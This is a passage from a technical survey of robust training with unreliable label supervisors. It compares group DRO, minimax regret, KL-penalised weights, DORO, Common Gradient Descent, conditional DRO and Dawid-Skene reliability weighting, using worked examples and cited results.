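If the noise rate entered for C is 20%, a perfect student appears wrong on 16.7% of C's inputs, so the adversary returns to C. If the rate entered is 40%, the estimate for a perfect student is −50%. The student would have to be wrong on a quarter of C's inputs before the estimate reached zero, so the adversary would overlook real mistakes there. A ten-point error in the noise rate matters less for a reliable supervisor because the denominator is larger.

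### Systematic errors remain

None of these methods removes a systematic error that the project has not modeled. A student can learn such an error, so it isn't part of the floor, and subtracting the floor doesn't remove it. This is why the student of the two essay teachers was still 4 points too generous, and why the labeler with the outdated rule had the highest regret.

Loss correction fails for a different reason. By checking against known answers, the project would find that the labeler with the outdated rule is wrong on 21.2% of scans, and it might enter this as a random flip rate. But the labeler is always wrong on some kinds of scan and always right on the rest. A flip rate of 21.2% treats each label as probably correct, so a student trained on this labeler would become fully confident of the wrong answer on the scans where the rule fails. To correct the error, the project would need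 a separate error matrix for those scans, so it would already have to know where the rule fails.

### Estimating the floor

The calculations above used exact floors, but in practice the floors have to be estimated. The obvious estimate is the training loss of the separate student, which tends to be too low because that student also fits some of the randomly flipped labels. If the separate students are large networks that memorize every label, every estimated floor is zero, and minimax regret becomes the same as group DRO.

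Noise floors are harder to estimate for small groups. Awasthi, Kale and Pensia (2024), in *Semi-supervised Group DRO*, give an example in which linear students use 20 features of each input. When a group has fewer labels than features, many students fit its labels perfectly, including some that do very badly on new examples from the same group. Awasthi, Kale and Pensia also expect small groups to have noisier labels, because annotators agree less about unusual cases. The estimated floors may therefore be least reliable for the groups with the noisiest labels.

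Their remedy is to label the small group's inputs with the student that does best on a larger group, then measure regret against those labels. This requires plenty of unlabeled inputs from the small group, and the student must also do well on that group. In their simulation, the method came close to the best possible result even with one labeled example from the small group. For supervisors, it would mean replacing a less active labeler's judgments with predictions of what a more active one would say. This removes the less active labeler's noise, but it also discards any knowledge that only this labeler has and carries over the more active labeler's systematic errors.

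Another option is to measure the floor on labels that the separate student has not seen. This estimate tends to be too high, because a student trained on limited data does worse than the best possible one. Konti and colleagues handle both kinds of error in a system for hospital patients, where groups differ in which medical tests they have had. They divide each group's data into several parts and hold out one part at a time. They use a second round of cross-validation on the remaining parts to choose the type of model, train it on those parts, and measure its loss on the held-out part. The second round is necessary because choosing and evaluating a model on the same patients would make the estimate too low.

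They then average the held-out losses and subtract a safety margin, half the width of a confidence interval for the average. They subtract it because a floor that is too high hides some of the group's regret, so the group gets too little attention. With unreliable supervisors, however, a floor that is too low can do more harm. For C, an ordinary 95% interval would give a margin of about 0.08 with 100 labels and 0.008 with 10,000. The largest regret in the solution for A, B and C was 0.060, so a margin of 0.08 could make C the worst case again.

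Konti and colleagues also show that only the differences between the floor errors matter. If every floor is too low by 0.05, every regret is too high by 0.05, and the adversary's choice stays the same. They report up to 79% lower worst-group loss than earlier methods on medical data. Their system also shares information between groups in a new way, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the subtraction.

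Zhang, Bai and colleagues multiply each group's regret by a factor that grows with its number of labels, so that a small group with an unreliable floor doesn't weaken the guarantees for the others. If the smallest group has 100 labels, the regret of a group with 10,000 counts 5.5 times as much as the smallest group's. This scaling gives a project's most prolific labelers more influence, whereas the safety margin gives more to the least prolific.

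He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks*, avoid training separate students altogether. They study models that learn several tasks at once, some with noisier labels than others, and estimate each task's regret from the slope and curvature of its loss:

$$L_k(\theta)-L_k^*\approx\tfrac12\,g_k^\top H_k^{-1}g_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient and $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss were shaped like a perfect bowl, this would be exactly the student's height above the bottom. Computing $H_k$ is impractical for a large network, so they approximate it with one number per parameter, based on the sizes of past gradients. He and colleagues report better results than with loss-based weighting when some tasks have noisy labels.

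The estimate has two weaknesses. It concerns the nearest local minimum, where the training loss may be zero for a network that can memorize. Random flips also make the gradient vary from one small batch to the next, so it can be far from zero even when the student is at the minimum, which could still give noisy supervisors extra weight.

### One reference model for every group

Training an extra model for each supervisor takes a lot of compute when there are thousands of them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues suggest using a single reference model instead, and subtracting its loss on each group from the student's loss on that group. The reference could be the student from pooled training.

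Earlier work in language modeling used this approach with topics or types of text as the groups. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), Oren, Sagawa and colleagues subtracted a simple baseline model's loss on each topic, because some topics are harder to predict than others. In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie, Pham and colleagues used a reference model to choose how much of each type of text to train on. They trained a small reference model on the default mixture, then trained a second small model with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference. They kept only the second model's average group weights and used them as the sampling proportions for training a model with 8 billion parameters. The large model's average accuracy on test tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the default proportions, and it reached the default model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps.

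Later comparisons were less favorable to DoReMi. *Aioli* (2024) found that no existing method for choosing the mixture, including DoReMi, consistently beat drawing equally from every group in average test perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *RegMix* (2024) trained many small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would work best. It matched or beat DoReMi with about a tenth of the computing.

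A short argument shows a basic limit of a shared reference. Suppose that the reference $\theta_r$ has the lowest possible average loss for the proportions $p_k$. Every student of the same type then satisfies

$$\sum_k p_k\big[L_k(\theta)-L_k(\theta_r)\big]\ge 0,$$

so its loss is at least as high as the reference's on one or more groups. The reference itself has a difference of zero on every group, which means that it already solves the worst-group problem. For A, B and C, subtracting the pooled student's losses would therefore lead straight back to the pooled student. A shared reference can lead to something different only if it is weaker than the student or has not finished training. The adversary then favors the groups that the reference had left unfinished.

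A poor baseline can also do harm. Mo and colleagues analyze an older method for linear students that centers each group's labels and then, in effect, subtracts the loss of a student that always predicts zero. If one supervisor's labels are unrelated to the inputs, no student can improve on that baseline for this supervisor, and the method returns the student that ignores the inputs. A single supervisor who labels at random would therefore do as much harm as in group DRO.

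### How many labels it takes

Even a project that knows every flip rate needs many labels from each supervisor to check that the student does well on all of them. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, calculate how many labels this takes in the worst case. Their setting has $k$ sources of labeled data, which may have different inputs, and a single classifier gives the most likely label for every input in every source. The learner may choose a different classifier for each source, but each one's error rate must be within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible for that source. Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted excess error, not the student's doubt.

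The number $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of candidate classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide points in a plane into two classes, it is 3.

When all the labels are correct, the total number needed grows roughly as $(d+k)/\varepsilon$, so each additional source is cheap. With a flip rate of 25% in every source, it grows at least as

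$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon}+k\cdot\min\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\,\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

With 100 supervisors, a VC dimension of 1,000 and a permitted excess of 1%, learning would require about 110,000 examples if the labels were correct and about 1.1 million if they were noisy, ignoring constants and logarithms. Nearly all of the extra examples would be used to check the result for each supervisor.

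The two terms in the minimum correspond to two ways of checking a classifier. One is to count how often it disagrees with the source's labels. Telling a disagreement rate of 25% from one of 26% takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, because chance causes differences of that size in smaller samples. The other is to learn a good classifier from that source alone, using on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ labels, and compare the two classifiers. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that no method does fundamentally better. In their hardest case, the classifier is wrong on at most one source, which could be any of them, so the learner has to check them all.

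The learner needs even more labels if the flip rate can vary from input to input and the learner doesn't know the lowest possible error for each source. The total number of labels must then also grow at least as fast as $k\sqrt d/\varepsilon$, which adds about 320,000 labels in the example. The true number may be higher, since no one has found a method that matches this bound.

The hardest cases involve sources with entirely different inputs. But A, B and C label the same kinds of inputs, so a classifier close to optimal on A's labels is also close to optimal on B's and C's. A project that assigns inputs to supervisors at random can therefore do most of its checking on the labels of its least noisy supervisor.

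## Limiting what the adversary can choose

Minimax regret and loss correction both need an estimate of how noisy each supervisor is. Another approach leaves the losses unchanged and restricts the adversary to keep it from putting all the weight on C or the coin-flipping D.

### A penalty on unequal weights

The mildest restriction charges the adversary for moving away from equal weights. With $K$ supervisors, the problem becomes

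$$\min_\theta\max_q\Big\{\sum_k q_kL_k(\theta)-\nu\sum_k q_k\ln(Kq_k)\Big\}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the adversary's weights and equal weights. It is zero when all the weights are equal and $\ln K$ when one supervisor has everything. The strength $\nu$ sets the price, and at $\nu=0$ the problem is ordinary group DRO. For given losses, the adversary's best choice is

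$$q_k=\frac{e^{L_k/\nu}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\nu}}.$$

This is the same as using a positive tilt of $1/\nu$ in tilted training, when all the supervisors count equally.

The table shows where A, B and C end up once the student has adapted to the weights and the weights to the student.

| Penalty strength ν | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Student's probability for the correct label | Log loss on correct labels |
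|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (group DRO) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 0.357 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 16% | 78% | 74% | 0.302 |
| 1 | 28% | 32% | 40% | 82% | 0.202 |
| Very large (equal weights) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 83% | 0.182 |

The penalty also changes the weight update. A standard version is

$$q_k\leftarrow\frac{\big(q_k\,e^{sL_k}\big)^{1/(1+s\nu)}}{\sum_j\big(q_j\,e^{sL_j}\big)^{1/(1+s\nu)}}.$$

The exponent $1/(1+s\nu)$ is slightly below 1, so the effect of old losses fades. Without a penalty, a lasting gap of 0.2 gave C about 22,000 times A's weight after 5,000 rounds. With $\nu=0.1$, the ratio levels off at $e^2$, or about 7.

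The number of good supervisors now matters too. Suppose D joins 999 supervisors who are all as reliable as A. Group DRO would still select a student that has learned nothing. With $\nu=1$, D gets about 0.4% of the weight and the student gives the correct label a probability of 95%. But with $\nu=0.1$, D still gets about a third of the weight, and the probability falls to 80%.

The penalty works whether or not noise coincides with supervisor identity, because it does not distinguish noise from difficulty. For the same reason, it limits the weight on a supervisor with hard inputs and excellent labels as much as the weight on a careless one. Setting $\nu$ high enough to protect against D therefore gives up most of the intended benefit of worst-group training.

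Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, prove a guarantee for this kind of objective. Their student is a single neuron, which multiplies the inputs by a vector of parameters $w$, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is squared error, and the labels may be wrong in any way at all, including systematically. Even this small student has a loss that isn't convex, so the earlier guarantees for group DRO do not cover it. The penalty can be the KL divergence or the $\chi^2$ divergence, and the result also holds without a penalty. (Under the $\chi^2$ penalty a supervisor's weight grows in proportion to its loss instead of exponentially.)

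Let $w_*$ be the neuron that solves the penalized problem exactly, and let $\mathrm{OPT}_m$ be its loss on its own worst group. With high probability, the algorithm returns a neuron $\hat w$ with

$$\lVert\hat w-w_*\rVert^2\le C\cdot\mathrm{OPT}_m+\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is an error that more data and computing can reduce. A similar bound, with another constant, holds for the loss of $\hat w$ under the group weights that are worst for $w_*$. This is what "constant-factor competitive" means: the result may be worse than the best neuron by a fixed multiple of that neuron's worst-group loss. The constant $C$ is greater than 1 and doesn't depend on the number of groups, the number of input features or $\nu$. Cao and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor of exactly 1 in their setting, even with one group. The guarantee requires inputs that rarely take extreme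 values and that vary enough in every direction. The number of examples grows roughly as $Kd/\epsilon^2$ for $d$ input features, which matches the best possible rate for convex losses without a penalty, up to logarithmic factors.

The guarantee is weaker when supervisors are noisy. If one of the essay graders has a variance of 100, $\mathrm{OPT}_m$ is at least 100, and the algorithm may miss $w_*$ by a multiple of that. More importantly, $w_*$ is only the solution to the penalized problem, and with a small $\nu$ it can lie close to the noisiest grader's own best fit. The theorem shows that the algorithm can approximately solve the problem despite bad labels, but not that the solution is accurate.

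### Averaging over the worst groups

Zhang and colleagues replace the largest group loss with the average of the $h$ largest. The adversary can then give each group at most $1/h$ of the weight. Each round multiplies the weights by exp(s × loss) as before, then cuts any weight above $1/h$ to $1/h$ and scales up the others so the total is 1 again.

Their example has 16 sources of zeros and ones. One source gives a 1 half the time, and the others give a 1 with probability 0.86, 0.87 and so on up to 1. The student must choose a single number, and the loss is the squared difference. Group DRO chooses 0.5, which suits only the coin-flipping source. Minimizing the average of the five largest losses gives 0.8. Compared with 0.5, this raises the loss on the coin-flipping source by 0.09 and lowers the average loss on the other 15 by 0.168.

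The 0.8 is the average of 0.5, 0.86, 0.87, 0.88 and 0.89, the values for the five sources closest to a coin flip. If the student chooses any probability above one half, its loss is higher on noisier sources, so the five worst groups are always the five noisiest. The same happens with supervisors who label the same kind of inputs. For A, B and C with $h=2$, the student trains equally on B and C and gives the correct label a probability of 77.5%. If D joins them, the student trains equally on C and D, and that probability falls to 60%.

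Soma and colleagues point out that restricting the weights helps when the outlier groups are a small fraction of those the adversary must include. With $h=100$, a single D among a thousand supervisors could get at most 1% of the weight, and the next noisiest supervisors would get the other 99%. They also describe a more general version that fixes a weight for each rank, such as 50% for the highest loss, 30% for the next and 20% for the third. But this adversary still gives the largest weight to the highest loss. To ignore the highest loss, training has to discard it before the adversary assigns weights.

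### Discarding the highest losses

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, do this for individual examples. They study methods that don't know the groups and train on the examples with the highest losses. One such method minimizes the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. DORO first sets aside a fraction $\epsilon$ with the very highest losses. For a batch of 1,000 examples with $\epsilon=1\%$ and $\alpha=10\%$, each training step has three parts:

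1. Compute the student's loss on every example and sort the losses.
2. Discard the 10 highest.
3. Change the student's parameters to reduce the average of the next 99, which are the worst tenth of those that remain.

The discarded examples can return in a later round if their losses have fallen.

To show the problem, Zhai and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. They repeatedly trained a model and removed the 200 examples it fitted worst, until they had removed 1,000 of 5,049. CVaR training had been erratic on the full dataset, but it was accurate and stable on the examples that remained. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, CVaR training got considerably worse, while ordinary training was hardly affected.

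The DORO paper evaluates its method on datasets without adding any label errors to those already present. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test examples.

| Dataset | Pooled training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The confidence intervals for CVaR with and without DORO overlap on CivilComments but not on the other two datasets. The researchers also used known groups to choose $\alpha$, $\epsilon$ and the saved version of each model.

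The discarded examples may be hard ones with correct labels. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose until $\epsilon$ reached 0.5% and then fell. Zhai and colleagues suggest that about 0.5% of the labels are wrong. But the smallest group contains only about 0.8% of the examples, so even a slightly larger $\epsilon$ could remove most of the group that the method should protect.

Discarding examples can work when the amount of label noise depends on the supervisor. Suppose the student already gives the correct answer to everything A, B and C have labeled. The flipped labels then have the highest losses, whoever supplied them. Discarding the sixth of the pool with the highest losses would remove exactly those labels, most of them C's, without anyone estimating C's flip rate.

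The same procedure can do a lot of harm if the student is still wrong on hard inputs, as the hospital's scans show. Suppose training discards every label the student disagrees with. These are the labels with the highest losses if the student is equally confident in all its answers.

| Labeler | Wrong labels discarded, per 100 scans | Correct labels discarded, per 100 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, hard scans | 1.6 | 19.6 |
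| Careless labeler, routine scans | 19.6 | 1.6 |

The careless labeler's data improve greatly, while the expert's data lose almost every label that could correct the student.

Zhai and colleagues suggest extending the idea to group DRO but leave the design to others. Discarding whole supervisors would be crude. Discarding the one with the highest loss would remove D, but C would then take all the weight. With several supervisors like D, this method would require knowing how many to discard, and it might discard an expert with hard inputs first.

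### Favoring gradients that help other groups

Common Gradient Descent is the algorithm that did better than group DRO in the noisy-group experiment of Piratla and colleagues. *Focus on the Common Good* gives its two updates, where $g_k$ is the gradient of group $k$'s loss:

$$q_k\leftarrow\frac{q_k\exp\big(s\,g_k\cdot\sum_j g_j\big)}{\sum_i q_i\exp\big(s\,g_i\cdot\sum_j g_j\big)},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\lambda\sum_k q_kg_k.$$

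The product $g_k\cdot\sum_j g_j$ measures how much a small step that reduces group $k$'s loss would reduce the total loss of all groups. It is negative if the step would increase the total loss.

Random flips make this product smaller because wrong labels partly cancel the effect of correct ones. If a student gives even odds on every input and can only change its confidence in the correct label, the slopes of the losses for A, B and C are proportional to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. A therefore gains weight fastest and C slowest, the reverse of group DRO.

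Piratla and colleagues also tested three groups that followed different rules. The correct boundary between the two labels rotated by 30 degrees from each group to the next. The first two groups had 499 examples each, and the third had 2. Group DRO divided its weight between the first and third groups, whereas Common Gradient Descent trained mostly on the second. The worst group's test log loss averaged 0.77 with group DRO and 0.59 with Common Gradient Descent. On real images with trustworthy labels, worst-group accuracy was also better with Common Gradient Descent than with group DRO, at 88.9% compared with 85.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% compared with 86.1% on CelebA.

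According to a theorem in the same paper, the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient of the average loss, with all groups weighted equally, is close to zero. If the loss is convex, that point is essentially the solution to pooled training with equal weights. For A, B and C, the algorithm would therefore produce the same 83% student as pooled training. Any further advantage must come from the path training takes, which matters for neural networks because they have many possible stopping points.

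The version for real experiments replaces the length of each gradient with the square root of the group's loss, since gradient lengths vary too much. The exponent is then

$$s\sum_j\sqrt{L_kL_j}\,\cos(g_k,g_j),$$

where the cosine is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the gradients of different groups are all perpendicular, only the group's own loss remains and the update is the same as in group DRO. If they all point the same way, the exponent is proportional to $\sqrt{L_k}$, so C gains weight faster than A. The noisy group in the experiment didn't take over, probably because a few hundred examples with random flips give a gradient that partly points in a random direction, which no other group shares. With very large amounts of data from each supervisor, this protection would be weaker.

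Supervisors who share an error can defeat the method. In the agreement test, six of the ten labelers follow the same wrong rule. On the inputs where the rule fails, their six gradients push the student toward the wrong answer and the other four push it toward the right one. If each push has strength $u$, the sum has strength $2u$ in the wrong direction. Based on these inputs alone, each round multiplies the weight of the six by $e^{2su^2}$ and that of the four by $e^{-2su^2}$, before rescaling. The method would therefore shift weight away from the accurate labelers. Pooled training with equal weights would also move the student toward the wrong answer, so Common Gradient Descent offers no extra protection on these inputs.

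### Adversaries restricted to simple functions

Random label errors have no pattern, so an adversary that can only describe simple patterns can't select them. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) builds on this idea. Like DORO, it doesn't need to know the groups during training. The adversary gives each example a weight $w(x,y)$ that depends on the input and the label, and the problem is

$$\min_\theta\max_{w\in\mathcal W(\gamma)}\mathbb E\big[w(x,y)\,\ell(\theta;x,y)\big],$$

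where $\ell$ is the student's loss on the example. The set $\mathcal W(\gamma)$ contains only functions with a short description, and $\gamma$ limits the length.

In practice the adversary is a small model that receives the label and the features from the student's last layer. One version is a single linear layer with parameters $\phi$ that outputs weights between 0 and 1. Training adjusts it to increase

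$$\mathbb E\big[(\ell-\tau)\,w\big]-\beta\lVert\phi\rVert^2,$$

so it raises the weight of examples with losses above a threshold $\tau$, while the penalty $\beta$ keeps the function simple. Such an adversary can pick out waterbirds on land, because the background is a simple feature. To pick out a random set of mislabeled photographs, it would have to memorize them.

The researchers added random label noise at several levels to the training sets of Waterbirds and CelebA. They compared the restricted adversary with ordinary training, CVaR and Just Train Twice, which trains one model, finds the examples it gets wrong and gives them extra weight in a second round. With noisy labels, the restricted adversary achieved clearly higher worst-group accuracy than the other methods on both datasets. Without added noise, Just Train Twice was about as good (86.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.3% for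 the restricted adversary), so the difference came from the noise. In a separate synthetic-data test, Just Train Twice gave extra weight mainly to the mislabeled examples, whereas the restricted adversary gave it only to the minority group.

This experiment spread the noise at random over the whole dataset. Noise that comes mainly from one supervisor is different, because supervisor identity is a very simple function. If the adversary is given the identity of each example's supervisor, a linear layer can select all of C's examples with one large coefficient, and the method then behaves much like group DRO over supervisors. The restriction can help only if the adversary is given the inputs but not the supervisor identities.

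Suppose the project hides the supervisors' identities and assigns inputs to A, B and C at random. All kinds of input then have the same average flip rate, 16.7%. If the student is wrong on 20% of hard inputs and 2% of routine ones, it disagrees with 30% of the labels on hard inputs and 18% on routine ones. The adversary correctly chooses the hard inputs, because C's noise falls equally on both kinds.

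Hiding the labelers' names from the adversary isn't enough if the inputs reveal them. If the careless labeler gets only routine scans from one machine, and that machine's images look different, a simple function of the image can select that labeler's data. Systematic errors cause a similar problem. If a labeler uses an outdated rule that fails on one recognizable type of scan, a simple function can find the wrong labels, and a student that answers those scans correctly has a high loss on them. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* warns that if the adversary can separate the mislabeled examples despite the restriction, the student may memorize their labels.

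### A worst case over the true labels

All these adversaries take the labels as given. In *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization*, by Guo, Yi and Wang, the adversary instead chooses among possible true labels. The method first estimates the probability that each possible label is correct, given the input and all the annotators' labels. The adversary may then change this estimate by a limited amount.

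With two labels, let $p(x)$ be the estimated probability that the correct label is 1. If the adversary may move at most $\rho$ of the probability from one label to the other, the problem is

$$\min_f\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{|p'-p(x)|\le\rho}\;p'\,\ell(f(x),1)+(1-p')\,\ell(f(x),0)\Big].$$

The algorithm limits the average change over the whole dataset, so the adversary can make larger changes to some examples. For a single example with log loss, the student's best prediction for the likelier label is its estimated probability minus $\rho$, but never below one half. Training against the worst case therefore makes the student less confident where the evidence is weak.

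The next table applies this to A, B, C and D with $\rho=0.1$, assuming that the supervisors make independent mistakes and that both labels are equally likely beforehand.

| Labels for one input | Estimated probability that the label is 1 | Student's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A says 1 | 95% | 85% |
| C says 1 | 70% | 60% |
| D says 1 | 50% | 50% |
| A and B say 1, C says 0 | 98% | 88% |
| A says 1, B and C say 0 | 59% | 50% |

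Adding D's answer to any row would change nothing, because a coin flip contains no information about the correct label.

Guo and colleagues also use the solution to decide which examples to train on. They assign the most likely label only if it is more probable than the second most likely by a set factor. Otherwise, they leave the example out for that round. In the last row of the table, the factor is only 1.4. They estimate the annotators' error rates from examples that a preliminary model fits well, and train two networks that supply each other with prior probabilities.

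They tested this on CIFAR-10 with five simulated annotators whose mistakes depended on the image.

| Average annotator error | Training on majority votes | Best competing method | Worst case over true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| About 35% | 76.1% | 82.0% | 87.4% |
| About 50% | 69.7% | 81.3% | 86.6% |

Training on correct labels gave 88.6%, so the method lost only two points even when half the annotations were wrong. Selecting examples and using two networks also contributed to the improvement, so the worst case alone doesn't explain it.

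Minimax aggregation of weak labelers instead limits the adversary through the supervisors' error rates. The project states a maximum error rate for each supervisor, and the adversary may choose any true labels that respect all of these limits. Suppose that A and B label the same items and disagree on 18.5% of them, and that the limits are their actual error rates, 5% and 15%. If A were right whenever they disagree, B would exceed its limit, so the disagreements on which A is wrong must make up at least 3.5% of all items. These errors use up most of A's 5% limit, and the adversary can make both supervisors wrong on at most 0.75% of the items. A student that copies A has a worst-case error of 5%, however bad the other supervisors are.

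In group DRO, adding a supervisor gives the adversary another option, so the best achievable worst-case loss can only rise or stay the same. In minimax aggregation, a new supervisor instead adds another limit on what the true labels could be. As long as the limits are correct, the worst-case loss can only fall or stay the same, even if the new supervisor is unreliable.

Both methods still depend on assumptions about the supervisors. If A is wrong on 15% of items, a limit of 5% excludes the true labels. Shared mistakes can also make the student overconfident. Suppose three supervisors always give the same answer and are wrong 15% of the time. Treating them as independent gives their answer a probability of 99.5%, and even after subtracting a $\rho$ of 0.1, the student is still more confident than the true 85%. Minimax aggregation handles this case correctly, because a 15% limit for each supervisor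 allows all three to be wrong on the same 15% of items.

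## Giving more weight to reliable supervisors

Giving the most weight to the supervisor who is most often right is the opposite of group DRO's rule. This is easy if the project team knows every supervisor's flip rate. Usually it doesn't, so it has to infer reliability from the labels or pay for some correct answers.

### The best weights when the flip rates are known

Suppose that several supervisors label the same item, that their mistakes are independent, and that both labels are equally likely beforehand. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyze the best way to combine the answers, which Nitzan and Paroush worked out in 1982. Supervisor $k$ votes with weight

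$$w_k=\ln\frac{1-\eta_k}{\eta_k},$$

and the label with the larger total wins. Each weight is the log odds that the supervisor is right, so the difference between the two totals is the log odds that the winning label is correct.

| Supervisor | Flip rate | Best voting weight | Share of the total | Group DRO's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 2.94 | 53% | 0 |
| B | 15% | 1.73 | 31% | 0 |
| C | 30% | 0.85 | 15% | 1 |

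A's weight exceeds the combined weight of B and C, so the best rule is to follow A even when both disagree. This gives the wrong label for 5% of items, compared with 6.3% for a simple majority vote and 30% for group DRO's weights, which follow C. If another supervisor as reliable as B joined, B, C and the new supervisor could together outvote A, and the error would fall to 3.1%. The coin-flipping supervisor D has a weight of zero.

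The same weights suit training on items with one label each. Among students that give a definite answer to every input, the one that makes the observed labels most probable has the fewest disagreements with them, counting each disagreement with supervisor $k$ as $w_k$. With A, B and C in equal shares, weighted training needs about a fifth fewer labels than pooled training to tell two similar students apart, which is a modest gain. If two coin-flippers replaced B and C, it would need about three quarters fewer.

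Weights based on a few test items can be badly wrong. For example, a supervisor who answers five out of five correctly has an estimated flip rate of zero and therefore an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich's Bayesian version avoids this. With a uniform prior on the flip rate, it gives a supervisor with $r$ right answers out of $n$ the weight $\ln\frac{r+1}{n-r+1}$, which is 1.8 for five out of five.

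### Inferring reliability from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Their model gives each supervisor an error matrix, like the one in forward correction, and estimates the matrices together with the correct labels. The procedure is called expectation–maximization (EM):

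1. Guess the label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each supervisor's labels with the guesses to estimate that supervisor's error matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every item. This is the label's overall frequency times the probability of each answer that the supervisors gave, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.
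4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

When the two labels are equally common and each supervisor has a single flip rate, step 3 is the same as the weighted vote above. The next table shows the procedure for A, B and C with an unlimited number of shared items.

| Estimated flip rates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the majority vote | 7.3% | 11.3% | 24.8% |
| Second round | 7.5% | 12.8% | 28.6% |
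| Third round | 7.2% | 13.2% | 29.4% |
| After many rounds | 5% | 15% | 30% |

The majority vote underrates A, because it counts A as wrong whenever B and C make the same mistake. Later rounds correct this slowly, and Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure".

Agreement alone can't rule out that every supervisor is usually wrong. Flip rates of 95%, 85% and 70% would produce the same data as 5%, 15% and 30% if every correct label were reversed. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual assumptions for ruling this out: that every supervisor is at least as good as chance, that they are on average, or that one particular supervisor is.

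The full model also needs a lot of data. With $L$ possible labels, it has $L(L-1)$ unknown numbers per supervisor, or 210 for each assistant labeling the 15 animals in dopanim. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that it often overfits small datasets. EM may also stop at a suboptimal solution because the problem isn't convex. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) avoids repeated guessing by solving equations for three supervisors at a time, but its error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of items, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many items.

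### When supervisors share mistakes

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model: once the correct label is fixed, one supervisor's answer says nothing about another's. Suppose instead that A works alongside C and a second model that always gives the same answer as C. The two copies never disagree, so the model concludes that both are perfect. A disagrees with them on 32% of items, so its estimated flip rate is 32%. The project would then train on C's labels, just as group DRO would. (The agreement test allows shared mistakes, but it needs most supervisors to be good.)

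Language models that act as judges do share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items from each of three datasets. The task was to judge how one sentence relates to another, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\bar\phi$, then $k$ judges are worth about

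$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. On the main dataset the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of those items, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method and voting weights based on accuracy, but even with access to the reference answers, these closed at most 11% of the gap. All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of items, and no set of weights can recover an answer that none of the judges gave.

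*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors.

Another approach is to learn the weights from how well the supervisors' opinions combine. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, used 126,522 photographs of retinas that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease. Two doctors agreed on a photograph's grade only 55.4% of the time. The researchers built a network to predict each doctor's grades, with a separate output for each of 30 doctors and one more for all the others. They then learned one weight per output by using the outputs for doctors who hadn't graded an image to predict the opinions of those who had. This tends to give more weight to a doctor whose mistakes differ from everyone else's.

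| Method | Wrong grades on test images |
|---|---|
| Train on the doctors' average opinion | 23.83% |
| Train on labels corrected with EM | 23.74% |
| One output per doctor, equal weights | 21.86% |
| One output per doctor, learned weights | 20.58% |

The correct grades for the test came from three retina specialists, who discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. Most of the improvement came from keeping the doctors separate and a smaller part from the weights. Correcting the labels with EM made almost no difference.

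### Learning the weights while training the student

RAVEN, the method of Jeon and colleagues for combining weak models, starts with models that have learned the task from correct labels but on different data, such as images from other hospitals. For image and text classification, training has two stages:

1. For the first 10%, 20% or 50% of training, the student learns only from examples on which all the weak models agree. Their weights are equal and fixed.
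2. The student then trains on all the examples, with the weighted combination of the weak models' predictions as the target. Each small update to the student comes with a small update to the weights, which raises the weight of weak models whose predictions the student already fits well.

The method is group DRO with the adversary's goal reversed. For the image tasks, the log loss on a weighted average of predictions equals the weighted average of the losses, so the objective is

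$$\min_\theta\min_q\sum_k q_kL_k(\theta),$$

where group DRO has a maximum over $q$.

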